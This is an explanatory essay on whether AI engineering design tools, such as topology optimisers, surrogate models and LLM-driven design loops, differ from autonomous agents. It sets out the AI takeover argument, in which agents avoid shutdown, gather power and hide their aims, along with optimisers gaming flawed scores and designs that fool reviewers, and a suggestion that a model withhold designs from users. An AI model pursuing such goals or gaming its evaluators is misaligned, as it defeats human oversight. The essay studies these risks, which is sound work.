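# AI tools for engineering design: can they be kept separate from autonomous agents, and what risks remain if they can?

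## What a design tool is and what makes a system an agent

AI design tools are programs that take a specification of something an engineer needs and return a design for it, a prediction of how it will behave or the result of a simulation. Engineers use them for aircraft parts, antennas, proteins, computer chips and the code that controls machines. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and adjusting them to what happens. The difference matters for AI safety because the main arguments that AI systems might one day take control from humanity concern agents, and a program that only returns designs seems to fall outside them. Whether it does depends on what makes a system an agent, which is easier to explain using one design task as an example.

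### One bracket, from specification to drawing

Ryan McClelland, a research engineer at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center (GSFC) in Maryland, makes brackets and mounts for spacecraft with commercial design software. His *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* explains the procedure to his colleagues. For example, a bracket might have to hold two components, of 5 and 10 kilograms, through a rocket launch while using as little metal as possible.

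The engineer first writes down where the bolts go, what load the part must carry, how far it may bend, and which materials would serve. She then marks two kinds of region in the software. "Preserves" are places where metal must stay, such as the pad around each bolt hole, which McClelland makes three bolt diameters wide and one thick. "Obstacles" are places where no metal may grow, such as the room for a washer and a wrench, or the path of a light beam. According to NASA, complex assemblies may also need space for a technician's hands. To set the load, she adds a fifth to the 15 kilograms to allow for the bracket itself. For the resulting 18 kilograms, a standard curve gives a launch load of about 32 times the pull of gravity, which she applies along each axis separately.

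Then she picks an objective. If she picks "minimise mass", the software removes metal until removing more would violate the safety factor or another limit she has set. McClelland generally prefers to ask for the stiffest shape at a fixed mass, and uses the minimum-mass run to find out what mass to fix. He usually starts with a mass that is a fifth of the supported weight, or 3 kilograms here, and sometimes gets down to a twentieth.

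From this point the software works alone. It fills the permitted space with small cubes, calculates the stress in them, removes material where the stress is low and calculates again. Finally, it wraps a surface around what remains. In an interview for create's *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, McClelland said that the program uses techniques like gradient descent, which makes repeated small adjustments in whichever direction improves the score. He said it is not generative in the same way as large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots. In Dezeen's *NASA uses AI to design hardware that is "three times better in performance"*, he estimated that people complete an iteration every week or two if things go well, while the software completes about one a minute.

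The output needs more work before it becomes a part. The engineer smooths away the lumps left by the cubes and runs a finer simulation, because the coarse one misses stress peaks near the bolts. The engineer also has to judge the finer simulation's results. In one of McClelland's examples, it gave a stress of 232.5 megapascals at a bolted surface because it treated the joint as infinitely rigid, and he tells engineers to use the value one mesh element away, 83 megapascals. Someone from the machine shop comments on whether the shop can make the shape. The engineer consults the inspectors before producing the drawing, and an inspector later measures the finished part. Specialists do further analysis on parts that will fly.

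*Evolved Structures* (McClelland, 2024) compares software and human designs for one real bracket. Two human experts, a designer and an analyst, spent two days on theirs. The software finished its designs in about an hour, and they were stiffer, stronger and easier to make. This is a single part, and McClelland devised the method he is reporting on, but the result explains why engineers want the software.

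In the bracket example, the simulation that scores each candidate shape is the evaluator; in other fields, a formula or a physical test does the same job. The cycle of proposing a design, scoring it and proposing a better one is the design loop. The software as a whole is a design tool, meaning an AI system or program that takes a specification and returns a design, prediction or simulation result for someone else to use. The important part of this definition is that someone else uses the result; the program never orders the aluminium or starts the milling machine.

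### What makes a system an agent

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, does not define the term but lists four properties that make a system more agentic: it reaches a goal without precise instructions on how to get there, affects the world with little or no human mediation, behaves as if it were pursuing an objective, and plans by working through a problem step by step. The bracket software has a little of the first and third properties. The user specifies the load the bracket must carry but not its shape, and the software adjusts the shape to improve its score at every pass. But the software changes nothing outside the computer until a person acts on the result, and it plans no further than the next adjustment.

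The European Union's wording, which *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adopts for reporting AI security incidents, makes a similar distinction, describing agentic AI as working "without step-by-step instructions" and toward "goals rather than isolated tasks". Neither account requires an agent to have an inner life. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the example of a robot that finds its way around a room and does complicated things there without humanlike beliefs about the room. An agent, then, is any system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and adjusting them to what happens. Most current agents consist of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that determines when to call the model and what to do with its answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists memory, a computer interface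 and a web browser among the things a scaffold typically connects to the model.

The most useful account of agency for sorting design tools comes from LawZero, an AI safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base agency on three "pillars": affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. A system can have each of these to a greater or lesser degree.

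Affordances are the actions open to a system. A scale can only display a weight, a chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish access (the channels through which a system can reach the world, such as an internet connection) from permissions (what its operators authorise it to do there, such as spend money). Affordances are seldom zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a longer statement of LawZero's case, gives the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who cannot act on the world however intelligent they are. It also points out that an AI system inside a sealed computer still has some affordances, because its human operators read what it produces and may act on it. For a design tool, one such channel is a drawing that an engineer goes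 on to build.

Fornasiere and colleagues define goal-directedness as the capacity to prefer one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) does not have it if training only fits it to observations, but it gains a preference once someone artificially doubles the weight on one category.

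The bracket software is an awkward case under this definition because, if a chess engine prefers winning, then an optimiser in a sense prefers a light bracket to a heavy one. But its "environment" is a block of simulated metal, the engineer supplies the preference, and the preference ends with the run. Nothing the program does favours a world in which somebody builds the bracket, or in which the program gets a faster computer. Confusing an objective over designs with a goal about the world makes every optimiser seem to be scheming. It would also be a mistake to assume that a system with an objective over designs could never come to have a goal about the world. Whether it could is a separate question that needs its own argument, and the answer depends a good deal on how developers train the system.

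The remaining pillar, intelligence, covers learning, memory and reasoning from what one knows. Fornasiere and colleagues call an entity agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars, and they hold that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. An intelligent system with strong preferences cannot affect the world if it has no affordances, and a system with many affordances has no reason to use them in any particular direction if it has no preferences. The point about affordances is weaker in practice, as the sealed computer illustrates. Designers can limit a tool's output to a drawing or a table of numbers, but a tool with no output would be useless.

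### Four senses of "non-agentic"

When people call a design tool "non-agentic", they may mean that it has no access to the world beyond its output, that it has no goals of its own, that a person decides each step, or that it works only in a narrow domain. Lack of access limits affordances, lack of goals is the absence of goal-directedness, and narrowness limits intelligence, or at least general knowledge. Human control of each step matches none of the pillars, because it describes how people use the system, which could change without any change to the system itself. People easily switch between these meanings because most of them apply to familiar design tools at once.

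Here are four systems that most readers will know, with the answer each gets in each sense.

| System | No access beyond its output? | No goals of its own? | A person decides each step? | Narrow domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Each turn of the drive, yes; the search for a route, no | Yes |
| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | Yes | Each use of the result, yes; the calculation, no | Yes |
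| Chatbot asked for a design, without tools | Yes | Doubtful | Yes, reply by reply | No |
| Coding agent with internet access | No | Doubtful | No | No |

A route planner takes a start and a destination and returns a route, which the driver may ignore. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, once proposed it as a model for advanced AI. A protein-structure predictor takes the sequence of a protein's building blocks and returns its three-dimensional shape, and it does this better than any person. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses it to show that superhuman skill in one field need not be threatening, because such a system is unlikely to have the general knowledge needed to escape human control.

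Both are only partly under human control, and so is the bracket software. A literal requirement that a person decide each step would rule out nearly all design software. *New AI "copilot" helps engineers design better structures* (Winn, 2026) describes the problem in topology optimisation, the family of methods that includes the bracket software. Users see only the finished design, and often have to start again if they want changes. Dat Ha and colleagues at MIT built a version that shows the designer regions of the structure while the algorithm is still generating it, and asks for feedback. This added only 15 seconds to the total design time, and the structures were easier to manufacture and bore higher loads before buckling. The researchers wanted better designs that engineers would trust. They had no reason to consider safety from runaway software, since every unsupervised step took place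 inside a computer model of a metal part. Human control of each step starts to matter for safety when the steps are actions in the world.

The chatbot is not narrow. Someone who asks it for a bracket may get a sensible drawing, but could also have asked for a poem or a business plan. As long as it has no tools, it can only reply, and the user decides what to ask next, so on access and control it looks as safe as the route planner. Its goals are harder to judge. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a language model trained purely to model the distribution of human text has no goals as a predictor, but that developers can easily give it some through a scaffold or later training. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes how a model might acquire goals without anyone intending it. The model learns from text by people, who have goals such as staying alive, and may take on some of those goals.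 Reinforcement learning, which rewards good performance on tasks, then pushes it away from faithful prediction and toward behaving as a coherent agent. Nobody can tell from the chatbot's designs whether it has goals, because the designs might look the same either way.

The coding agent fails on access, control and narrowness. Given the bracket task, it might write its own optimiser, look up the strength of an alloy online, send the file to a machine shop and, if its permissions allow, pay for the part. The engineer wrote a one-sentence instruction and might see nothing more until the part arrives. As with the chatbot, it is doubtful whether the system has goals of its own or only pursues the one it was given, but the question matters more here because the agent can act.

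Passing one test gives little assurance of passing another. A chess engine is very narrow, yet it is goal-directed by LawZero's definition. LawZero's own proposal, the Scientist AI, is meant to have very broad knowledge and no goals. A chatbot without tools has no access beyond its output, but connecting it to a browser gives it more access without changing the model.

### Why the difference matters

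The argument that AI could take over goes roughly like this. Developers train an agent by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and they cannot be sure it ends up with the goal they meant. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and controls more money, computers and people. A capable agent with the wrong goal therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown, to gather power, and to hide both aims until nobody can stop it. It does not need to be malicious. The result would be what *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates this active version from a passive one, in which people hand over important decisions because they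 trust the systems or because competitors are doing it. Takeover here means AI systems, or a few people using them, gaining control that the rest of humanity cannot reverse. Opinions on its probability vary widely. But the active version needs a system with goals about the world and the means to act on them. That is why the philosopher Joe Carlsmith builds his form of the argument around systems that make and carry out plans, and why the argument does not seem to apply to the bracket software.

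If engineers could get their spacecraft parts, drugs and chips from design tools alone, they might have much of the benefit of advanced AI without that danger. Three questions complicate this. The first is whether design tools can stay separate from agents as they grow stronger, when a scaffold or a browser is so easy to add. The second concerns harmful use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes this as misuse and distinguishes it from an AI system pursuing the wrong goal, since a misused system may work exactly as its designers intended. An engineer can enter the loads on a missile part into bracket software as easily as the loads on a telescope mount. The third is how far separation, where it holds, weakens the case for expecting a takeover, given that a few people with sufficiently powerful design tools might attempt one without any agent.

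## How design software searches, and why its results can have properties nobody asked for

Almost all design software works by search: it goes through possible designs, looking for one that scores well. The software describes each candidate as a list of numbers, x. For the spacecraft bracket, x records how much metal sits in each small cube of the permitted space. The evaluator turns x into a score, f(x), such as the stiffness of the part, and constraints exclude any candidate that breaks a limit, such as a bracket heavier than 3 kilograms. Written out, the task is to

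maximise f(x) over all x, subject to g(x) ≤ 0,

where g(x) is the amount by which a design exceeds the limit (here, its mass minus 3 kilograms).

Computing f(x) is usually the step that takes the most computation. The drag of a car depends on how air flows around it, so the software must solve the equations of flow for every shape it scores. A wing that has to work at several speeds needs a score at each. *ShapeBench* (Fazliani, Chawla and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 103 aerodynamic design problems, combines such scores by adding them up or taking the worst.

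The scoring formula includes only what somebody has put into it. A score for stiffness, for example, has no term for how hard the part is to machine. A score for drug molecules may include a penalty for toxicity, and reversing the sign of that penalty makes the same program search for poisons.

Design software has far too many possible designs to check them all. A bracket made of only 1,000 cubes, each full or empty, has about 10 to the power of 301 possible shapes. Search methods differ mainly in how they choose the few designs they check.

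### How the main methods pick the next design

Gradient-based optimisation starts from one design and improves it in small steps. The software simulates the design and computes the gradient, a list showing how much the score would change if each number in x went up slightly. It then moves every number a little in the direction that helps, and repeats until no small change improves the score. It returns a single design, which depends on the starting design. The crude way to compute the gradient is to change each number slightly in turn and simulate again, which takes 1,000 extra simulations for 1,000 numbers. The adjoint method instead solves one further set of equations derived from the simulation. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (Starostina, Hermann and colleagues, 2026) notes that this yields all the derivatives with about as much computation as one more simulation. The adjoint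 method only works if somebody can differentiate the simulation.

Shape optimisation and topology optimisation both use gradients, but shape optimisation only moves the surface of the part. It cannot open a hole in the middle, because the gradient it follows is zero everywhere except at the surface. *MechFoundry* (Luo, Conte and colleagues, 2026), a system that sets up and runs structural analyses, gets round this by adding a second variable for whether there is material at each point, so that holes can appear anywhere. The bracket software works on the same principle, which is why its parts look like bones.

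Evolutionary search needs only a score for each design, so it can run on physical tests as well as simulations. The program starts with a population of designs, often random ones, and scores them all. It copies the better ones more often, mixes pairs of them, makes a few random changes and scores the new generation. After enough generations, it returns the best design it has found. The drawback is that it needs many scores. On a glider-wing problem in *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave two evolutionary methods and a Bayesian one four hours each, and the methods evaluated only 11 to 79 designs in that time. Their own gradient method took a median of 47 minutes and produced better wings.

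Bayesian optimisation suits problems where each score takes hours to compute. The program starts with a handful of designs with known scores and fits a statistical model that predicts the score of any untried design, with a margin of uncertainty. It picks the design with the best prospect of beating the best so far, either because the prediction is high or because the uncertainty is wide. It then simulates that design and refits the model. At the end, it returns the best design it has simulated. The method struggles when there are many variables. Starostina and colleagues cite a version that needed about 20 to 30 evaluations just to find which two of 100 variables mattered.

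A surrogate model replaces the slow evaluator with a fast one, and any of these methods can use it. Engineers simulate some hundreds of designs, train a neural network to predict the results, and have the search query the network. According to Fazliani and colleagues, simulating the air around a passenger car takes about 90 processor-hours, while a surrogate needs a little over a minute. The procedure in *CANTO* (2026) is typical. The researchers trained a surrogate on 400 simulations of a car-like body, started from the lowest-drag shape in the data that met the constraints, and followed the surrogate's gradients to better shapes. They then ran the full flow simulation, with about 22 million cells, on the resulting shapes.

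Generative models work in the other direction. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) distinguishes forward methods, which learn to score designs and then search, from inverse methods, which learn to produce a design from a desired score. Inverse methods train on the same pairs of designs and scores. The user gives the trained model a target, such as a drag coefficient, and it generates as many candidate designs as she wants. Many inverse methods use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a design is left. Inverse methods run into difficulty when the user asks for a score better than any in the training data, which is usually why she is using the tool.

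None of these methods is best in general. Fazliani and colleagues ranked optimisers on each of their problems and found almost no correlation between the rankings (the average was 0.013, where 1 would mean the same order every time). Bayesian optimisation was among the best methods for a delta wing and among the worst for a combat drone.

### Why the best-looking design is worse than it looks

Suppose a tool has to choose among 1,000 equally good candidates. Its evaluator makes a small, independent error on each one, and the errors follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The tool returns the candidate with the highest score, which is just the one with the largest positive error. That error is about 3.2 on average for 1,000 candidates and about 4.9 for a million. Only one draw in 1,000 exceeds 3.1 and only one in a million exceeds 4.75, so the largest of that many draws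 tends to land near there. Searching a thousand times as many equally good candidates therefore raises the winner's score by more than one and a half units on average without finding a better design.

Real candidates do differ in quality. If their true quality also varies with a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 1,000 will score about 4.6 above the average, and about half of that lead is real. Search still helps, because the engineer gets a design about 2.3 units better than average, though she would be wrong to expect 4.6.

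Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, call this inflation the "selection tax". They prove that when errors average zero and large ones are no more common than on a bell curve, the expected overestimate for the winning candidate is at most 2σ√(ln N), where σ is the typical size of the errors and N is the number of candidates. With σ = 1, the ceiling is 5.3 for 1,000 candidates and 7.4 for a million. If the errors meet these conditions, the ceiling therefore rises slowly as the search considers more candidates.

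Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate can have an R² (the standard measure of predictive accuracy, where 1 is perfect) arbitrarily close to 1 and still pick the worst candidate available. This is possible because R² averages over all the candidates, while a search picks just one. For example, suppose the surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 10,000 on average. An engineer who tests 100 candidates at random has about a 1% chance of finding an overrated one. A search through 10,000 has about a 63% chance of meeting at least one, and if the overrating is large enough, the search returns that design.

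Ma and Zhao compared surrogates' accuracy with search quality on problems where they knew every true answer, such as choosing among 15,625 neural-network architectures. The correlation between R² and how much worse the search's result was for relying on the surrogate was as low as 0.33. Wing design may differ, but something similar happens there. Fazliani and colleagues report a wing-section surrogate whose average error on drag is as low as 0.37% in smooth flow. When they searched for the section with the best ratio of lift to drag, the surrogate was off by about 9% on the best design and by up to 18% on some others considered during the search. The error grew partly because dividing one prediction by another magnifies errors, and partly because the search had reached the edge of what the surrogate could predict.

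### Designs that fool the surrogate

Unlike the random errors in the bell-curve example, a learned surrogate's errors follow a pattern, and they are worst for designs unlike any in the training data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe this problem for cases where engineers have a fixed table of past experiments and cannot run more, for instance because making each protein is expensive. Almost any list of numbers is a possible x, but only a small fraction of those lists describe a workable protein or aircraft. The program trains a model on the table and then follows the model's gradient toward higher predicted values. Most directions lead away from workable designs, to regions where the model has no data and may predict anything. If the model predicts too high a value there, the program keeps climbing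 and ends up with a design that "fools" the model and may not even be valid.

Later work has given this several names. *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, calls it "objective hacking". *HFORD* (2026), on designing the tiny coils in radio chips, calls it "optimization illusion". There, a surrogate that did well on test data shows an almost perfect match to the target, but an electromagnetic simulation of the same layout shows a large error. Others say the optimiser "exploits" the surrogate. The word suggests intent, but the algorithm only moves toward higher scores, and an overestimate raises the score just as a real improvement does.

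Affinita and colleagues designed a wing and its controls together for a small unpowered glider that had to land in a short distance. They predicted the wing's performance with a surrogate, a model that imitates the standard program XFoil. The surrogate returns a confidence value with every prediction, and they normally exclude designs where it is low. When they dropped that rule, the predicted landing score, where lower is better, fell from 192 to 160, an apparent 17% improvement. But the surrogate's confidence had dropped almost to zero, and the upper surface of the new wing section crossed the lower one, which is physically impossible. XFoil itself failed to produce an answer for the new design at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. With the rule in place, the surrogate's median error was 3.5%.

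Fazliani and colleagues found much the same with cars. Every shape their optimisers produced had a very low predicted drag and an absurdly drooping rear. The fault was obvious from the pictures, but few people could spot a comparable fault in a picture of a protein or a chip.

Trabucco and colleagues addressed this problem by making the surrogate pessimistic. During training, they run a 50-step search from known designs, then push the model's predictions down at the points it reaches and up on the real data. This makes the final search less likely to leave the region the data covers. Their method performed best on four of seven problems. Other remedies limit the search instead of the surrogate. *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026) keeps pulling the shape back toward valid ones during the search. *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for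 High-Confidence Design* (2026) measures how far a proposed optimum lies from the training designs and, if it lies too far, runs the full simulation before accepting it.

All of these have the same drawback. If the penalty is too weak, the search ends up at nonsensical designs, and if it is too strong, the search never moves beyond the designs already on file. No setting removes the problem, because an engineer who wants something better than anything on file needs the search to go where the surrogate is least reliable.

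Ma and Zhao suggest letting a surrogate's predictions decide what to try next but basing every conclusion on real evaluations. They prove that under this rule a bad surrogate can waste simulations but cannot make a wrong design pass. They also construct a case with two candidates in which a system without the rule approves the wrong one every time, because it treats the surrogate's predictions as measurements. To decide whether to trust a surrogate, they let it pick winners from many fresh pools of candidates and test only the winners. If 59 winners in a row pass, the failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. In their experiments, screening with a surrogate that had passed such a test cut the number of real evaluations 25-fold.

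They also cite a materials project that screened millions of candidate crystals by predicted stability. An automated laboratory working from the rankings reported dozens of new compounds within weeks, but other researchers reviewed the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

### Two searches that ran on real hardware

These remedies assume that someone can check results against the slow simulation or an experiment. Two well-known projects connected with the University of Sussex scored every design on a physical device instead of in simulation, and they show that a search can produce unexpected results even without a surrogate.

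*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The search used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuit the user sets by loading a string of bits. The task is easy with a clock, but Thompson did not provide one, and many people thought it could not be done that way. He limited the search to 100 cells in a corner of the chip, each of which passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones.

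The program kept a population of 50 strings of 1,800 bits. It loaded each string onto the real chip, played the resulting circuit ten half-second tones in random order, and scored it by the difference in average output between the two kinds of tone. The experiment took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500 the output looked right, and by about 4,100 the last stray spikes were gone.

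Thompson then held cells at fixed values, one after another, to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and a few of those had no connected path to the output. Holding one of these cells at a fixed value still made the circuit perform much worse. He suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The gates were not behaving as logic gates either, and partway through the run the output waveforms would have looked absurd to a digital designer.

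The circuit did what Thompson had asked for, but it also depended on conditions he had not specified. It worked over the 10-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved. When he heated the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones. To gauge whether the circuit would work on another chip of the same model, he moved it to a different corner of the same chip, where it lost about 7% of its score. Another 100 generations of evolution restored a perfect score.

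Human designers avoid this dependence by following rules, such as using a clock and treating every signal as 0 or 1. These rules also make it possible to understand the circuit. The search had no such rules, so it used whatever raised the score. Thompson thought this was an advantage because it produced a very small circuit, but it also makes the circuit hard to trust.

The second project went further from what its makers wanted. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt by Layzell, then at Hewlett-Packard, to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. He wanted 25 kHz from ten transistors, without the capacitors that engineers normally use. A computer set programmable switches on a board to connect the transistors and sampled the output 20 times over 2 milliseconds. It then computed

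score = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the size of the output signal, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies in the 20 samples, and k a constant. The second part is largest when the frequency is steady and on target (below 60 Hz, only a counts). Layzell had added a for a sensible reason. Ten transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so early runs gave the search nothing to build on, and he decided to reward any output, even noise, to get it started.

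Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency. But an oscilloscope showed that some high-scoring circuits were not oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. These signals stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The search had in effect built a radio, using the circuit board's copper tracks, connected to an open switch, as its aerial. The voltage rose if someone put a hand near the aerial.

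Other circuits also depended on equipment in the laboratory. Some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, some circuits had incorporated the measuring oscilloscope and stopped when Layzell disconnected it. He also simulated an oscillator that worked on the board, including all the stray capacitance he expected it to contain, but the simulated version did not oscillate.

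Thompson's score rewarded what he wanted, and his circuit met it by unexpected means. Layzell got a radio because his score also rewarded something he didn't want. The radio also bears on the idea that a design tool has no access to the world beyond its output. Nobody had given those circuits a way to receive signals from the room, and the search made one out of parts it had for another purpose. However, this could only happen because the transistors were real. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could not have done it, because a simulation contains only the effects that its programmers thought relevant. A search in simulation can find bugs in the simulation, which may be just as surprising, but it cannot find physics that nobody programmed.

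### A design that works and is still dangerous

In all these examples, the design had a flaw that somebody could find by testing it against its purpose. *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a 2020 essay by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, describes a case with no such flaw. A user asks a future language model for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he can build in his garage. The model gives him a design that works as promised, he puts the plans online, and soon everybody has cheap, clean power. But the design is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have told the user this if he had asked, but he never did.

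The harm in this story happens because nobody asked the right question and because plans cannot be taken back once they are public, even though the model has no hidden goal and tells no lies, and the user means well. Wentworth compares the model with a table saw, which is safe only if the person using it is careful. That is mostly fine for a saw, since anyone can see what the blade would do to a hand. But people want powerful AI for problems they cannot work out themselves, where they are least likely to know what could go wrong. He adds that leaving a danger to users creates a new chance of failure every time somebody uses the tool, while having the designers handle it creates only one.

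One commenter objected that nothing is inherently safe, including a knife, and that people who favour tools over agents claim only that a tool would not be working against its users. The commenter added that accident rates have fallen for centuries as people learned to handle dangerous technology, so the risk each time they use it may keep shrinking. The argument about accident rates is fair for accidents that people can survive and learn from, but weaker for a design that lets anyone build a nuclear weapon, since one accident of that kind may be too many.

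Another commenter said this story is about misuse and the spread of dangerous technology, and has little to do with AI having the wrong goals. This seems right, since a human inventor could have made the same mistake, and the remedies are mostly the same as for other dangerous knowledge, such as controlling who can use the model. But access controls would not have stopped the user in the story, who was careful and well-meaning and would have passed any background check.

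One objection concerned how a text predictor would answer. Suppose 99% of the people clever enough to invent such a generator would notice the danger of a bomb and keep quiet. Text that begins "To make a fusion reactor" would then come from the remaining 1%, and a model that imitates human writing would imitate the people who had missed the danger. Learning from published text might therefore select for this oversight. The argument is speculative, and it does not apply to models that developers have trained beyond imitation, as they now do with all the leading ones.

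Specialists have in fact thought about fusion power and weapons for a long time. Princeton's energy and environment centre, ACEE (2016), concluded that a 1,000-megawatt fusion plant could conceivably make enough material for one fission bomb within a week, after perhaps a few weeks of preparation. The plant would not itself be a bomb, and inspections would make the activity hard to hide, because a country with only fusion plants has no good reason to hold uranium or thorium. The scenario is more worrying for a design so new that it has no specialists yet.

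### What each kind of check can catch

Engineers have three main ways to check a design before relying on it. They can simulate it again in a different and usually slower program, build it and test it, or formally verify it. In formal verification, a computer checks every step of a proof that a mathematical model of the design has a stated property for every permitted input. Engineers use this method mostly for chips and control software. The table shows which failures each method catches.

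| What went wrong | Independent simulation | Physical test | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| The surrogate overrated the design (glider wing, cars) | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the proof covers the overrated property |
| The design relies on effects missing from the model (Thompson's circuit) | Misses it, or rejects a design that works | Catches it if it matters during the test | Misses it |
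| The design fails in conditions nobody tried (heat, another chip) | Catches it if someone simulates them | Catches it if someone tests them | Catches it for conditions inside the model |
| The score rewarded the wrong thing (the evolved radio) | Only if it measures something else | Only if it measures something else | Only if the stated property is the right one |
| Nobody asked about a danger (the fusion generator) | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

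Checking a design in an independent simulation costs much less than building it, and it exposes most of the false improvement that comes from using a surrogate model. The measured gain usually shrinks too. In the stent study by Starostina and colleagues, a design that was 25% better by the measure they optimised was 14% better in a fuller model that the search had not used. The second simulation must not share the first one's simplifications, or it will repeat the same mistakes.

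Physical tests catch effects that no simulation includes, but only under the conditions of the test. A search that scores its designs with physical tests will fit them to those conditions. To counter this, Thompson planned to score every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit that depended on one chip would score badly. He was not certain this would work, because no set of chips covers every possibility.

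A proof covers every case, which no test can do, but it applies only to a model of the device. If Thompson had verified his circuit as a network of logic gates, the proof would have ignored the unconnected cells, which the real circuit needed. Verification therefore works best when designers have already forced the device to behave like the model. Makers of ordinary chips do this with clocks and fixed voltage levels, but an unconstrained search tends to produce designs that break those rules.

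Someone also has to decide what to check. Luo and colleagues point out that a program can verify the calculation of how an object bends, but nothing like a software test suite exists for the earlier decisions about how people will use the object, where the loads go and what it is made of. They had two panels of AI reviewers grade these decisions for 50 everyday objects, and agreement between the panels was only slight to fair (between 0.19 and 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement). If automatic reviewers agree this little about objects such as a park bench, it would be hard to rely on them to judge a new kind of reactor.

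None of these checks would find the bomb in Wentworth's story, because they all compare the design with a list of requirements, and "cannot become a weapon" was not on the list. A standing list of such questions would mean that users need not think of them, but it would cover only the dangers people already know. For other dangers, the user could ask the model what he ought to be asking, but he would then have to judge an answer about a design he does not understand. One commenter on Wentworth's essay proposed that the model should refuse to hand over a design until it judges that the user understands the consequences. The model would then have to predict well what people would object to, which would make it rather different from the bracket software.

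### Whether strong search is already a kind of agency

Every design method described above optimises, and some go through millions of candidates. The commenter who compared tool AI with a knife said that it would not work against people "because it isn't optimizing at all". This is the usual reason given, but it is false for design tools. If design tools differ from agents, it must be for another reason.

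One can argue that a search program is a very simple agent, and that a coding agent is the same kind of thing with more intelligence and more ways to act. Thompson's program fits the definition of an agent because it pursued one objective through 5,000 generations, chose which circuits to try on a real chip, and took account of every result while its author was busy elsewhere. Bird and Layzell, in an article with Webster and Husbands (2003), call the evolved radio "structurally autonomous", meaning that it could build its own sensors independently of a human designer.

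The other answer is that the program, like the bracket software, has an objective that covers only designs, and no goal about the world. This is true even of a search on real hardware. Layzell's search found the radio waves in his laboratory because they changed a circuit's score within 2 milliseconds, and nothing that happened to the circuit afterwards could affect that score.

The second answer is the better one for the question of takeover, but it makes a design tool's safety depend on how designs are scored, and engineers can change the scoring. If they scored designs by whether reviewers approve them, the search would move toward designs that look good to reviewers, whether or not they are good, just as Layzell's search moved toward the radio. It would do this without any plan to deceive anyone. If they scored designs by what happens in the world over the following year, the search would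 favor whichever designs changed the world in the rewarded direction, by any means, and it would be hard to say what an agent has that such a search lacks.

The design may also be an agent. Engineers use these methods to find control software, and Trabucco and colleagues' test problems included choosing the weights of a neural network. A search with no goals about the world can return a controller that acts in the world for years, and nothing about the search guarantees that the controller has no such goals.

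## What happens when a language model runs the design loop

In the software described so far, a fixed rule picks the next design, for example by taking a step along the gradient or randomly changing a good candidate. A language model can instead read the results of the last simulation and write the next design, while a scaffold of ordinary code runs the evaluator and returns the score. The model can draw on what it has learned about engineering, and it can try a design just to get information. This is much of what an agent does, so it matters what else the scaffold lets the model do.

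### Fifteen simulations of a stent

The stent study by Starostina and colleagues is the most detailed example. A stent is a small mesh tube that holds a narrowed blood vessel open. This one is made of magnesium, which dissolves in the body over time. A balloon expands it from about 10 mm across to about 23 mm, which bends its zigzag struts open at the corners, called crowns. Magnesium alloys are less ductile than the metals in permanent stents, so damage begins at the crowns. The task was to reduce how much the metal permanently deforms there (the strain) without narrowing the inside of the stent, making it shorten more as it opens, or using more metal. The score was the 90th percentile of the strains in the 60 crowns. Only six crowns exceed that value, so a design must lower the strain in nearly every crown to improve its score.

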